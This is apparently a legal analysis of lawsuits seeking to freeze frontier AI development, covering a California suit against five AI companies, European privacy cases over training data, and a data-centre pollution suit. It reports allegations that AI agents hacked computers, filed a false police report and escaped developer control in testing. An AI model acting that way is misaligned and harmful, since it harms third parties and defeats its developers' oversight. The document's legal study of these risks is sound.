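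The judge would then have to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p tests with no failures. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tests. A model that misbehaves at that rate and handles 10 million tasks a day would still misbehave about 100 times a day. The judge would have to decide whether that is acceptable, which would depend on whether a typical failure is a rude reply or an intrusion into a hospital's network.

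The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way outside testing. If experts cannot agree on whether those assumptions hold, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If OpenAI must prove alignment, the condition amounts to a ban until someone knows how to prove it. If the states must prove misalignment, they would probably need an incident first.

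Self-improvement makes this harder, because once a model has changed itself, the model in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. A judge could order new tests after every significant change and appoint an expert to decide which changes are significant. That would work for a model that OpenAI updates every few months. But if a model changed itself every day, 300,000 tests might not finish before the next change, and the order would then in practice prohibit self-improvement.

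## Four nonprofits against five AI companies in California

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five companies from building AI systems more capable than the ones they already had. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's AI division. Like Florida, the nonprofits sued in state court under a consumer-protection statute. Unlike Florida's attorney general, they have to show a loss of their own because they are private organisations.

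Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for the four groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no defendant had responded by November 13 and no court had ruled. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first responses will probably arrive in mid-December or later. Until then, predictions of the companies' defence must rely on legal doctrine and what OpenAI argued against Hunt and Florida.

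### What the order would prohibit

An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News describes the request as a ban on developing or deploying new AI models. The terms are somewhat narrower. As EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) sets them out, each company would have to stop:

- developing or deploying any system more capable than its own most capable system on the date of the complaint;
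- letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research towards more capable ones.

The companies could keep selling their existing models and could presumably train new ones that were cheaper but no more capable. The second prohibition targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human involvement. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports the plaintiffs' argument that the danger could grow as companies rely more on their own models to build the next ones.

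Courthouse News describes an earlier case in which plaintiffs asked a court to suspend commercial access to OpenAI's products, and their development, until the company had completed certain tasks, such as setting up an independent council to approve uses of the products and a fund to compensate the plaintiffs. The reported terms of the freeze requested in 2026 include no such tasks. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, said the freeze should last until the technology is "under control", which is too vague for a judge to apply as a test. California judges can modify an injunction when circumstances change, so the freeze need not be permanent, but the companies wouldn't know what they had to do to end it.

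### Borrowing other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can treat a business's violation of almost any other law, whether a statute or a rule developed by judges, as unfair competition. This is usually possible even when the other law gives private parties no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the claim relied on a criminal statute. Private plaintiffs can obtain injunctions and the return of money, but not damages.

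*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists three public policies that the groups say the companies have violated: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. Nuisance is the most important for a freeze. California normally lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. A nonprofit would find it very hard to show such an injury when the catastrophe it fears would harm everyone. The groups are therefore suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which instead requires a loss of money or property, and they think they can show one.

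The first column below gives the five practices that, according to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls unlawful.

| Practice | Is it happening now? | Main difficulty for the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | At least in part | No California statute prohibits it |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | The companies are working towards it | Neither term has a settled legal meaning |
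| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | The parties will dispute this | The catastrophe has not happened |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Yes, in several incidents | The remedy may not require a freeze |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Yes, at least during testing | Most escapes so far did limited damage |

The claim about hacking has the firmest basis in existing law, because California already prohibits knowingly entering a computer system without permission. The companies might answer that no employee knew what the agents were doing. The groups cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously, but barring that defense does not prove that anyone at the company had the knowledge the computer-crime statute requires.

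Even if the groups prove the hacking, a judge could order better containment and leave the companies free to train. The groups therefore need to show that containment doesn't work, which is why so much of the complaint is about control. It alleges that "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News. A limit on capability is the obvious remedy if a judge accepts that, but the freeze looks excessive if the judge thinks offline training environments and better monitoring would prevent most intrusions.

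### Staff time as lost money

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over minor violations that had not hurt any client. That year voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". California's attorney general, its district attorneys and some city attorneys can still sue without such a loss.

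The four groups claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten. They rely on the California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping members respond. The court held that this time was worth money and that its loss could support a suit. An organisation can sue on this basis if it spends resources, other than on the lawsuit, to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that the mission is genuine and predates the dispute.

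Suppose Irreplaceable can prove that two employees spent 120 hours in August helping schools protect their computers against AI agents, and cancelled a training course to do it. At $50 an hour, it lost $6,000. That would resemble the medical association's claim, and the small sum would not matter, because California courts require only some economic loss. If the employees spent the same hours writing articles in favour of a freeze, the companies would call it ordinary campaigning. If they spent the time collecting material for the complaint, the loss would not count in court.

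The groups' past work on AI helps them meet one part of the test, by showing that they cared about AI before the dispute, but hurts them on another, which is showing a loss. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for Public Citizen, cited a report on generative AI that the organisation had published in April 2023. By the time it sued, Public Citizen had a director of federal AI governance, who had commented publicly on attacks by AI agents. 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public's Right to Know* reports that Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had joined a court filing in defence of public access to information about training data. But a company can argue that an organisation set up to work on AI safety loses nothing by doing that work.

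This objection is most serious for the Alliance. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so it might show that it took staff away from that work. Irreplaceable may have the best claim, since EconoTimes specifically reports that it moved resources from other projects. All four nonprofits want the same order, so one plaintiff with standing may be enough.

The groups also have to connect their losses to each defendant. If anyone caused them to lose hours responding to the Hugging Face intrusion, it was OpenAI, and those hours do not show that Google caused them any loss. The complaint refers to the harms threatened by "each" company, apparently to address this problem, but the groups will need records showing a loss from each one.

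Federal courts take a stricter view. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the case the Hawaii court used against Hunt, medical associations opposed to abortion also argued that they had diverted resources. After the government relaxed the rules on an abortion drug, they had paid for studies, petitions and public education about it. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" through such work. It left in place *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord's lies about vacant apartments directly interfered with an organisation's housing counselling. Helping schools after an intrusion might be close enough to the counselling in *Havens*, but most of the four groups' work is probably closer to the medical associations' advocacy.

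The federal decision came eleven months after the California one, which had drawn on earlier federal cases about diverted resources. The companies could ask the California Supreme Court to follow the federal courts and narrow its rule. A trial judge in San Francisco can't narrow it, so the groups should get past this stage if their records are good. I expect the companies to contest standing anyway, because Proposition 64 gives them a respectable argument that voters didn't want this statute used for policy campaigns.

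### If the companies move the case to federal court

The companies would have trouble removing the case to federal court. The groups rely on a California statute, so the suit does not obviously arise under federal law. A difference in the parties' home states would probably not help either, because defendants generally cannot remove on that ground if any served defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. The companies might argue instead that the hacking allegations raise questions of federal law, or that they build some models for the federal government.

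If one of these arguments worked, the companies would face the same choice that OpenAI would have faced had Hunt sued in state court. To stay in federal court, they would have to argue that their models had injured the nonprofits. If they denied the injury, the judge would have to send the case back to state court in San Francisco rather than dismiss it. *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* therefore protects the companies mainly against plaintiffs who choose federal court. An unsuccessful removal would still delay the case by some weeks or months, as it did for OpenAI in Florida.

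The companies would still have some access to the federal courts. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the US Supreme Court reviewed a state court's judgment because the judgment itself injured the defendants. It did so even though the original plaintiffs would have lacked federal standing. A developer under a freeze could likewise ask the Court to decide whether the order violated the Constitution.

### Models that do not exist yet

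The groups have a good textual answer to the objection that they sued too early. The Unfair Competition Law allows an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the companies openly plan to build more capable models. The plaintiffs say in their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, that California law lets them seek a freeze without waiting for a mass casualty event. They could add that some of the danger arises before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so no one could have sued over them under a rule that requires a model to be on the market first.

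The companies would probably rely on *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission* (1982), in which landowners objected to guidelines on when the commission could demand public access to beaches in return for building permits. The California Supreme Court declined to rule until the commission had applied the guidelines to a particular permit, because the result would depend on the facts of each property. Similarly, a judge cannot examine how dangerous an untrained model is, because it has no test results and its developer has not yet chosen its safeguards.

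The groups claim that greater capability is dangerous as long as nobody can control it. Because this claim covers every model above the line, they can avoid predicting what any one model will do, which makes the dispute easier to decide now. The breadth of the claim also makes the case harder to win, because they need evidence about all of those models rather than just one. A developer could answer with a single plausible exception, such as a model that proves theorems better than its predecessor but has no access to the internet. The complaint about AI-directed research is riper than the rest because the plaintiffs say the companies are already doing that research.

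### Whether a risk can be a nuisance

Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. Platkin says that the companies create a public nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups point to both past incidents and potential future harm.

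California courts have used nuisance law against an important industry before. In *People v. Gold Run Ditch & Mining Co.* (1884), the state sued a company that mined gold by washing away hillsides with jets of water and letting the debris run into the American River. The California Supreme Court upheld an injunction, although the company argued that custom and legislation had long accepted the practice. The case gives plaintiffs who want to stop AI development a strong precedent on the power of a court, but the harm from mining was already visible, because debris had raised riverbeds and buried farmland.

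The companies' best precedent is *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), in which owners of property near an airport complained that large tanks of jet fuel might explode. A California appeals court held that fear of a future injury could not by itself support a claim for private nuisance. The ruling is awkward for the groups, who fear that a model might someday escape. They can answer that the case concerned private nuisance, and that no tank had exploded, whereas AI agents have already broken into computers and, according to the complaint, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

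That answer works for further incidents of the same kind. A factory that has had several small chemical leaks will probably have another, but a court would want expert evidence before concluding that the next one would kill thousands of people. The groups have to make a similar step from intrusions and false reports to bioweapons and extinction. The executives' warnings, which Florida also uses, help to show that the companies knew of the danger, which matters in nuisance law. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable partly because they had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing it was hazardous, though in that case the lead was already in the homes.

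The requirement that the interference be unreasonable might help the groups when the probability of harm is small, because judges weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. A judge who accepted that exposing people to a risk is itself a harm could therefore give some weight to a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though that chance would fail the federal *Winter* test. The judge would still need some estimate of the risk from the models the order would stop. The best-known figure in the complaint is the 25 per cent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to AI's future going "really, really badly", but it covers every developer and has no time limit.

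Anthropic has also supplied evidence that money could not repair the harm. In a November 10 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Athrappully describes, it said the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer could pay, a later award of damages would be worth little to the victims. But companies describe severe outcomes in such filings without saying how probable they are, so this evidence bears on the size of the harm, not its likelihood.

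### Five developers and everyone else

The Hawaii court faulted Hunt for leaving OpenAI's competitors free to carry on. The groups answer much of that objection by suing five developers. This also answers OpenAI's objection that Florida's order would bind only one company. *Gold Run* also helps them, because other mines were polluting the same river and the court did not treat that as a defence.

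The order would still not bind developers in China or American companies outside the suit. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are. Suppose the best outside developer is eight months behind the best defendant and keeps improving at the same rate. It would reach the frozen level after eight months and then pass it. The freeze would therefore delay any dangers from the world's most capable model by eight months, or longer if outside developers depend on copying the defendants' work. Outside developers make little difference to dangers that come from the defendants' own agents, such as further intrusions.

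The companies would probably add that the United States would fall behind China, an argument the Trump administration has used against regulation. A state judge has no good way to evaluate this argument, but may be reluctant to ignore it when weighing the public interest.

A separate complaint accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of making an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News. CBS News also reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, have all expressed support for a slowdown. If they want one but fear competition law, a court order could help them, because a company that obeys an injunction is not making an agreement with its rivals. A settlement in which all five companies accepted the same limits would be riskier, since the plaintiffs in the other case could call it a new agreement.

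### Leaving the matter to the legislature

Remedies under the Unfair Competition Law are discretionary, and California appeals courts have held that a judge may abstain from a case that would require deciding complex economic policy or doing a regulator's work. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital district sought to hold a health insurer liable for losses caused by an intermediary's failure. The court abstained because it would have had to decide how insurers should pay and supervise such intermediaries. Deciding how capable AI should be allowed to become is a much larger policy question.

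The companies can also argue that California considered something like the rule the nonprofits want and chose disclosure instead. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing certain large models if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties.

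The nonprofits would reply by citing *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that a law permitting conduct protects a business from a claim of unfair competition, but a law that merely fails to prohibit the conduct does not. The 2025 act does not give developers permission to train whatever they like. In the complaint, as Common Dreams quotes it, the nonprofits argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

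Two nursing home cases show that abstention can be a close call. In both, the plaintiffs accused operators of providing too few hours of nursing care. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), the court abstained because a state agency was better placed to calculate the hours. In *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), another court let the suit continue, largely because the legislature had given residents an express right to sue. The nonprofits have no comparable right, and the law sets no capability limit for a judge to enforce. But California also has no agency that decides whether a training run may proceed, so a judge who abstained would not send the nonprofits to a better forum.

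Abstention may be the companies' best defence against the freeze. It is a much weaker defence against an order to keep their agents out of other people's computers, because courts routinely enforce prohibitions on hacking. The companies might also ask the judge to wait for Congress. Boston 25 News notes that Democrats who stress the need for regulation have just won control there, but a judge cannot know whether or when that will lead to a law.

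### What "more capable" means

Like the eight states' condition about alignment, the phrase "more capable" may be too vague to enforce, because models are good at different things. The scores and prices in this example are invented:

| | Best model on November 12 | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Biology | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Finding software flaws | 70 | 40 | 70 |
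| Cost per task | $10 | $10 | $1 |

Model A is a better programmer but much less useful to a hacker. Model B does no better on any test, but a user could run ten copies for the price of one, which might make it more dangerous than either of the others. The order's wording does not settle whether the company may build either model. Developers also don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they train it, so a company could breach the order by accident.

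The groups might answer that developers understand "more capable" well enough, since they routinely advertise a new model as their most capable yet. *Acuna* supports a practical reading. The order in that case barred gang members from annoying or harassing residents of a San Jose neighbourhood, and the California Supreme Court thought the context made those words clear enough. A judge could also replace "more capable" with a list of tests and a ceiling on the computation used in training. Computation is easy to measure, but better algorithms get more out of the same amount, so models could still become more capable under the ceiling.

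Each company would also have a different limit. If Meta's best model is weaker than OpenAI's, Meta could not build one that matched what OpenAI already sells, even though doing so would bring the world no closer to a dangerous threshold. The order would then preserve OpenAI's lead, which is an odd result under a law against unfair competition. A company with a powerful unreleased model would also benefit, if that model counts as its most capable system. The groups would need discovery to find out which models each company had on November 12.

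Delay hurts the plaintiffs because the freeze they seek has a fixed date. News reports mention no separate motion for a preliminary injunction, perhaps because of the cost of the security that California, like the federal courts, requires from private plaintiffs. Without such an injunction, the companies can release better models while the case proceeds. If a judge imposed the freeze in 2028 and kept the November 2026 limit, the companies would have to withdraw two years of products on which customers had come to depend. A judge would more likely move the limit to the date of the judgment, which would let the companies keep everything they had built in the meantime.

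## Meta and X in Europe: urgent applications against training on personal data

The California nonprofits have to prove that AI has cost them money, but a recognised consumer association in Germany can ask a court to stop a company from misusing personal data even if the association has lost nothing. Ireland's data protection regulator can make a similar request. German and Irish courts dealt with three urgent applications of this kind between August 2024 and August 2025, one over X's training of its chatbot Grok and two over Meta's training of its language models. In the Meta cases the applicants also knew when the training would start, which opponents of a training run rarely do.

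The applications relied mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including in public posts, and a company needs one of six legal grounds to use it. Meta relied on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f) rather than consent, the best-known ground. To use this ground, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless a specific exception applies, for example because the person has plainly chosen to make the data public.

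Hardly anyone would go to court over a few old posts, so Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows EU countries to let organisations sue without instructions from anyone affected. A 2020 directive on representative actions requires those countries to let qualified organisations seek injunctions on behalf of consumers without proving that any consumer suffered a loss. Germany applies both rules through its Injunctions Act. Under these rules, standing, the issue that ended Hunt's case, depends mostly on whether the organisation meets the statute's criteria.

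### The Irish regulator and Grok

X runs its European business from Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the main regulator for its users across the EU. On May 7, 2024, X began processing those users' public posts to train Grok. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that several consumer organisations had complained and wanted interim orders. The commission claimed X had refused to stop the processing or postpone the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

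The commission then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The Irish Statute Book's *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court* allows the commission to apply to the High Court when it considers that people's data rights need urgent protection. The court can make any order it thinks appropriate, including one that suspends or prohibits the use of the data. The power provides temporary protection until the commission takes further steps.

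Euronews' *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* (2024) dated the filing to Tuesday, August 6, while the Data Protection Commission (2024) dated it to August 8. By either date, X had been using the posts for three months. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, found the application urgent because X had apparently accepted that users needed extra protections, but had introduced them months after it started using the posts and had not given them to all users at once. She also referred to a letter indicating that the data were being used to train Grok. The regulator had evidence about X's training process because it had been corresponding with the company.

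X denied breaking the law, called the proposed orders "draconian" and argued that they would stop it from running essential functions of its platform in Europe. The court never ruled on that claim. On August 8 X gave an undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce like an order. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes it as suspending the use of posts processed between May 7 and August 1. On September 4 X made the promise permanent and undertook to delete the data. Its lawyer said X had already deleted it, and Reynolds struck out the case.

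The regulator stopped the disputed use within days of going to court, which no plaintiff in the American cases against training has managed. But it had asked for an order covering any AI system that X trained on its users' data, and it accepted a promise that covered only 12 weeks of posts. The reported terms don't mention the model that X had been training on those posts. Nobody obtained a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

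The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb thought the suspension insufficient and complained to regulators in nine EU countries, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*. The Data Protection Commission later opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates the inquiry's announcement to the second quarter of 2025, and the commission does not seem to have published a decision since.

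### Cologne: a ruling four days before training

Meta had first planned to start training on European users' posts on June 26, 2024, but postponed the plan after objections from the Irish regulator, which also supervises Meta, and others, including the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. On the day the X case ended, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion on AI training. In December 2024 the board accepted that legitimate interests could justify such training. Meta revised its plan, and the Irish regulator let it proceed on condition that it report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

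On April 14, 2025, Meta announced that from May 27 it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments and on users' conversations with its AI. The consumer association sent a warning letter on April 30 and applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court on May 12, limiting its request to the public posts and comments. The court heard the case on May 22 and ruled the next day, 11 days after the application and four days before training was due to start.

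The judges held that the Injunctions Act entitled the association to sue over a GDPR violation, even before the violation happened. The association did not need to identify a user whom the training would harm. Meta had to prove that it needed the data, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that this was somewhat more likely than not.

Meta produced copies of its notices to users and a sworn statement that its objection forms worked. The association described cases in which the forms had failed, but the judges did not think these showed a general problem. Hamburg's data protection commissioner gave his views at the hearing. The court had no independent examination of Meta's training system.

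The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, or only users' conversations with its AI. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, because Meta wanted a model adapted to regional customs. In their view, people who had posted publicly since June 2024, when Meta first published its intention, had to expect AI training. Users did not have to expect it for earlier posts, but the judges thought they could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private, and had about six weeks to do so.

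This did not protect people who appear in somebody else's posts. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), guidance from the Hamburg commissioner, explains that a user's objection does not cover photos of that user on other accounts. The user can only ask the owners of those accounts to object or to delete the photos. The court acknowledged this gap but still ruled for Meta, partly because the posts were already public and Meta had removed some identifying details.

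Sensitive data were the hardest part of the case. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, the EU Court of Justice had held that the Article 9 prohibition covers a whole dataset if the company collects the items together and at least one of them is sensitive. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's dataset would contain such items. They applied the exception for data that a person has plainly made public to information that users had published about themselves, but no exception covered what users had written about other people.

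The Cologne court relied on a 2019 ruling of the EU Court of Justice on search engines. Under that ruling, a search engine operator has to apply Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data to a particular result only after the person concerned asks for its removal. The Cologne court reasoned that Meta, which was not looking for sensitive data, likewise had no duty to remove an item until someone asked. It feared that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, even though EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in the technology.

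The search-engine comparison is open to doubt, and the judges themselves expressed doubts about it. They noted that they could not refer the question to the EU court in urgent proceedings, and that the court hearing the main case would have to consider doing so. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports. The association could not appeal, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

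The association had a second claim, under the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining a user's data from different services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The judges held that "combining" means deliberately linking the same person's data, as in an advertising profile, and that mixing partly de-identified fragments from many people does not count.

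The ruling also ended another attempt to stop the training. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), citing press reports, reports that the Hamburg commissioner had started his own urgent procedure to keep Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. He had given the company until May 26 to reply. According to Moos (2025), in *Update Datenschutz*, he dropped the plan after the judgment, for the reasons the court had given.

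### Schleswig: one month too late

SOMI, a Dutch foundation that represents consumers, tried again in another German court on June 27, 2025. On August 12 the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected its application as inadmissible because the matter was no longer urgent. Meta had also disputed that SOMI met the conditions for a qualified organisation, including the rule against making a profit, but the court did not decide this.

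German law presumes that an application under the Injunctions Act is urgent, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the applicant waited too long. Most German appeals courts allow about a month from the day the applicant knows for certain that a violation is coming. The Schleswig judges held that this day was April 14. SOMI therefore had until mid-May, almost two weeks before the training started, but it did not apply until 74 days after the announcement.

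In Germany, the announcement of the training was enough for an urgent application, and an applicant who waited for the training to begin lost the right to make one. An American plaintiff in SOMI's position would instead worry about suing too early, before the injury had happened.

| | X, Ireland | Meta, Cologne | Meta, Schleswig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Data Protection Commission | Consumer association | SOMI |
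| Basis for applying | Section 134, Data Protection Act | Injunctions Act | Injunctions Act |
| Application | Three months after the start | 15 days before the start | 31 days after the start |
| First result | Undertaking on August 8, 2024 | Ruling after 11 days | Ruling after 46 days |
| Outcome | X stopped using the posts | Refused on the merits | Refused for delay |

SOMI answered that it had understood the extent of Meta's plans only at the Cologne hearing on May 22. The judges replied that Meta's April notices had already covered everything SOMI complained of, and that the Cologne association had managed to apply by May 12. Even counting from the hearing, SOMI took 36 days to apply. It sent Meta a warning letter on June 13. Its lawyers had also acted for the Cologne association, and they received the written reasons for the Cologne judgment that same day. The dates suggest that SOMI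 decided to act after reading why the first case had failed.

SOMI told the court that it still did not know how much data Meta was using. The judges thought this could count against SOMI's case, since they could hardly assess unspecified practices. SOMI claimed, for example, that Meta was also training on data from advertising partners, and cited Meta's privacy policy. Meta denied this and said such data was unsuitable for training. The judges found the denial plausible because the policy only listed kinds of data that Meta might receive. An applicant in urgent proceedings cannot use American-style discovery to test such a denial.

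The deadline makes sense because an applicant who can wait two months for an order can probably wait for an ordinary trial, and a defendant that has prepared for a start date shouldn't face an emergency application a month after it. The rule is harsher when the applicant represents the public, because consumers who had no influence over SOMI bore the consequences of its delay. SOMI could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, but the training would continue in the meantime.

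### Data that stays in the model

Suppose someone wrote on Facebook in 2019 that a named colleague had epilepsy. During training, this post and millions of others each slightly change a very large number of weights, so no single weight contains the sentence. If Meta later deletes the post from its dataset, the weights stay the same. To remove the post's influence reliably, Meta would have to retrain the model without it. Meta could also filter the model's answers or train the model further to suppress the information, but a determined user may still be able to recover traces of it.

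The Cologne court accepted that a company can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that a model may "remember" personal information and reproduce it. But it considered this unlikely for a detail that appears only once in an enormous dataset, like the colleague's epilepsy. Meta said at the hearing that it would exclude from future training any data it could not delete from the current model. The judges thought the information would then gradually fade, which reduced the danger of permanent harm. The association did not seriously dispute this.

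The argument about fading works only if people stop using the old model. Meta had published the weights of earlier models in its Llama series. If it did the same with a model trained on the posts, leaving the posts out of the next model would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The Hamburg commissioner had told the court that Meta was developing models anyone could use independently of its platforms, though he was discussing what users could have expected.

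The Schleswig judges were more sceptical. Meta had told them that its model was extremely unlikely to disclose a private person's data, but that Meta could not rule this out. The judges inferred that the data must be in the model, since it could not otherwise disclose them, and added that changing the model's instructions might undo some of the safeguards. The inference is sound for some of the data, but it does not show how much the model retains. The judges also thought Meta was very probably violating Article 9 by using sensitive data about people without accounts. These remarks did not affect the result, because the application had already failed for delay.

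One of the Schleswig judges' remarks considerably weakens the Cologne ruling. They observed that people can look themselves up in a search engine but cannot find out whether their data are in Meta's training set or model. Under the Cologne approach, Meta need not remove a third person's sensitive data until that person asks, but the colleague with epilepsy may never know that there is anything to ask Meta to remove.

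The Hamburg commissioner had argued in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. According to Pesch (2025), who relies on two unnamed sources, the commissioner expressly gave up that view at the Cologne hearing. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 takes a middle position, requiring regulators to examine how likely each model is to disclose personal data.

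Whether a model contains personal data affects what a court can do after training. If it does, the developer is still processing those data whenever it stores or copies the model, and the GDPR still applies. A ruling in 2027 about a model trained in 2025 would then have some practical effect. The board's opinion mentions deleting an unlawfully trained model as a possible sanction, one the US Federal Trade Commission has already used. If the model contains no personal data, the violation is largely over once training ends.

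The Schleswig judges agreed that courts grant interim relief to prevent violations that are hard to reverse, but concluded that the case for urgency is most obvious before the data is used. SOMI applied after a month of training, and by then the difficulty of removing the data had become a reason it should have applied sooner.

### Later developments and the limits of privacy law

No ruling in main proceedings over Meta's training seems to have followed, so the EU Court of Justice has probably not received the question the Cologne judges left for it. EU lawmakers may answer it first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that legitimate interests can cover AI training. The proposal would also create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to avoid them. The developer would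 have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep the model from revealing them. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. If adopted, it would give developers a firmer basis than the search-engine comparison, and future applicants would have to show that the developer had not tried hard enough.

None of the three courts considered whether the models were dangerous. The Cologne judges explicitly set aside harms a finished model might cause, such as disinformation and manipulation, because these were not yet foreseeable enough and people could sue over them separately. They used "risk" to mean only the chance that the model would reveal something about a particular person.

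The Meta cases are still useful to someone with no connection to the company, because they show how early notice can make review possible before training begins. Meta's start date was public six weeks ahead, which gave a prepared plaintiff time to get a hearing and a reasoned judgment, and Meta had to justify its plan. A safety statute could set up the same procedure for dangerous training runs, but judges would need a safety standard to apply, which the GDPR does not contain.

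The association sought to keep only one category of data out of the training. Even if it had won completely in Cologne, Meta could have started on May 27 with all the other data, and most of the training would have been unaffected. A developer that trained only on licensed scientific papers and computer code would face little legal risk under the GDPR, even if the resulting model were much better at designing pathogens or breaking into computers.

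## NAACP v. xAI: neighbours challenge the data centre

Someone who cannot stop a training run directly can challenge the building or power supply it needs. Pollution and planning laws are much older than any law on AI, and they give neighbours clearer rights. The main example is a suit by the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. It concerns the gas turbines that power a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trains Grok. The NAACP complains only of air pollution and makes no claim about Grok's dangers.

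### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon powered it with gas turbines. According to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*, it ran them without a permit under an exemption lasting 364 days. The NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025. xAI later removed 20 of its 35 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts, and the data centre kept running.

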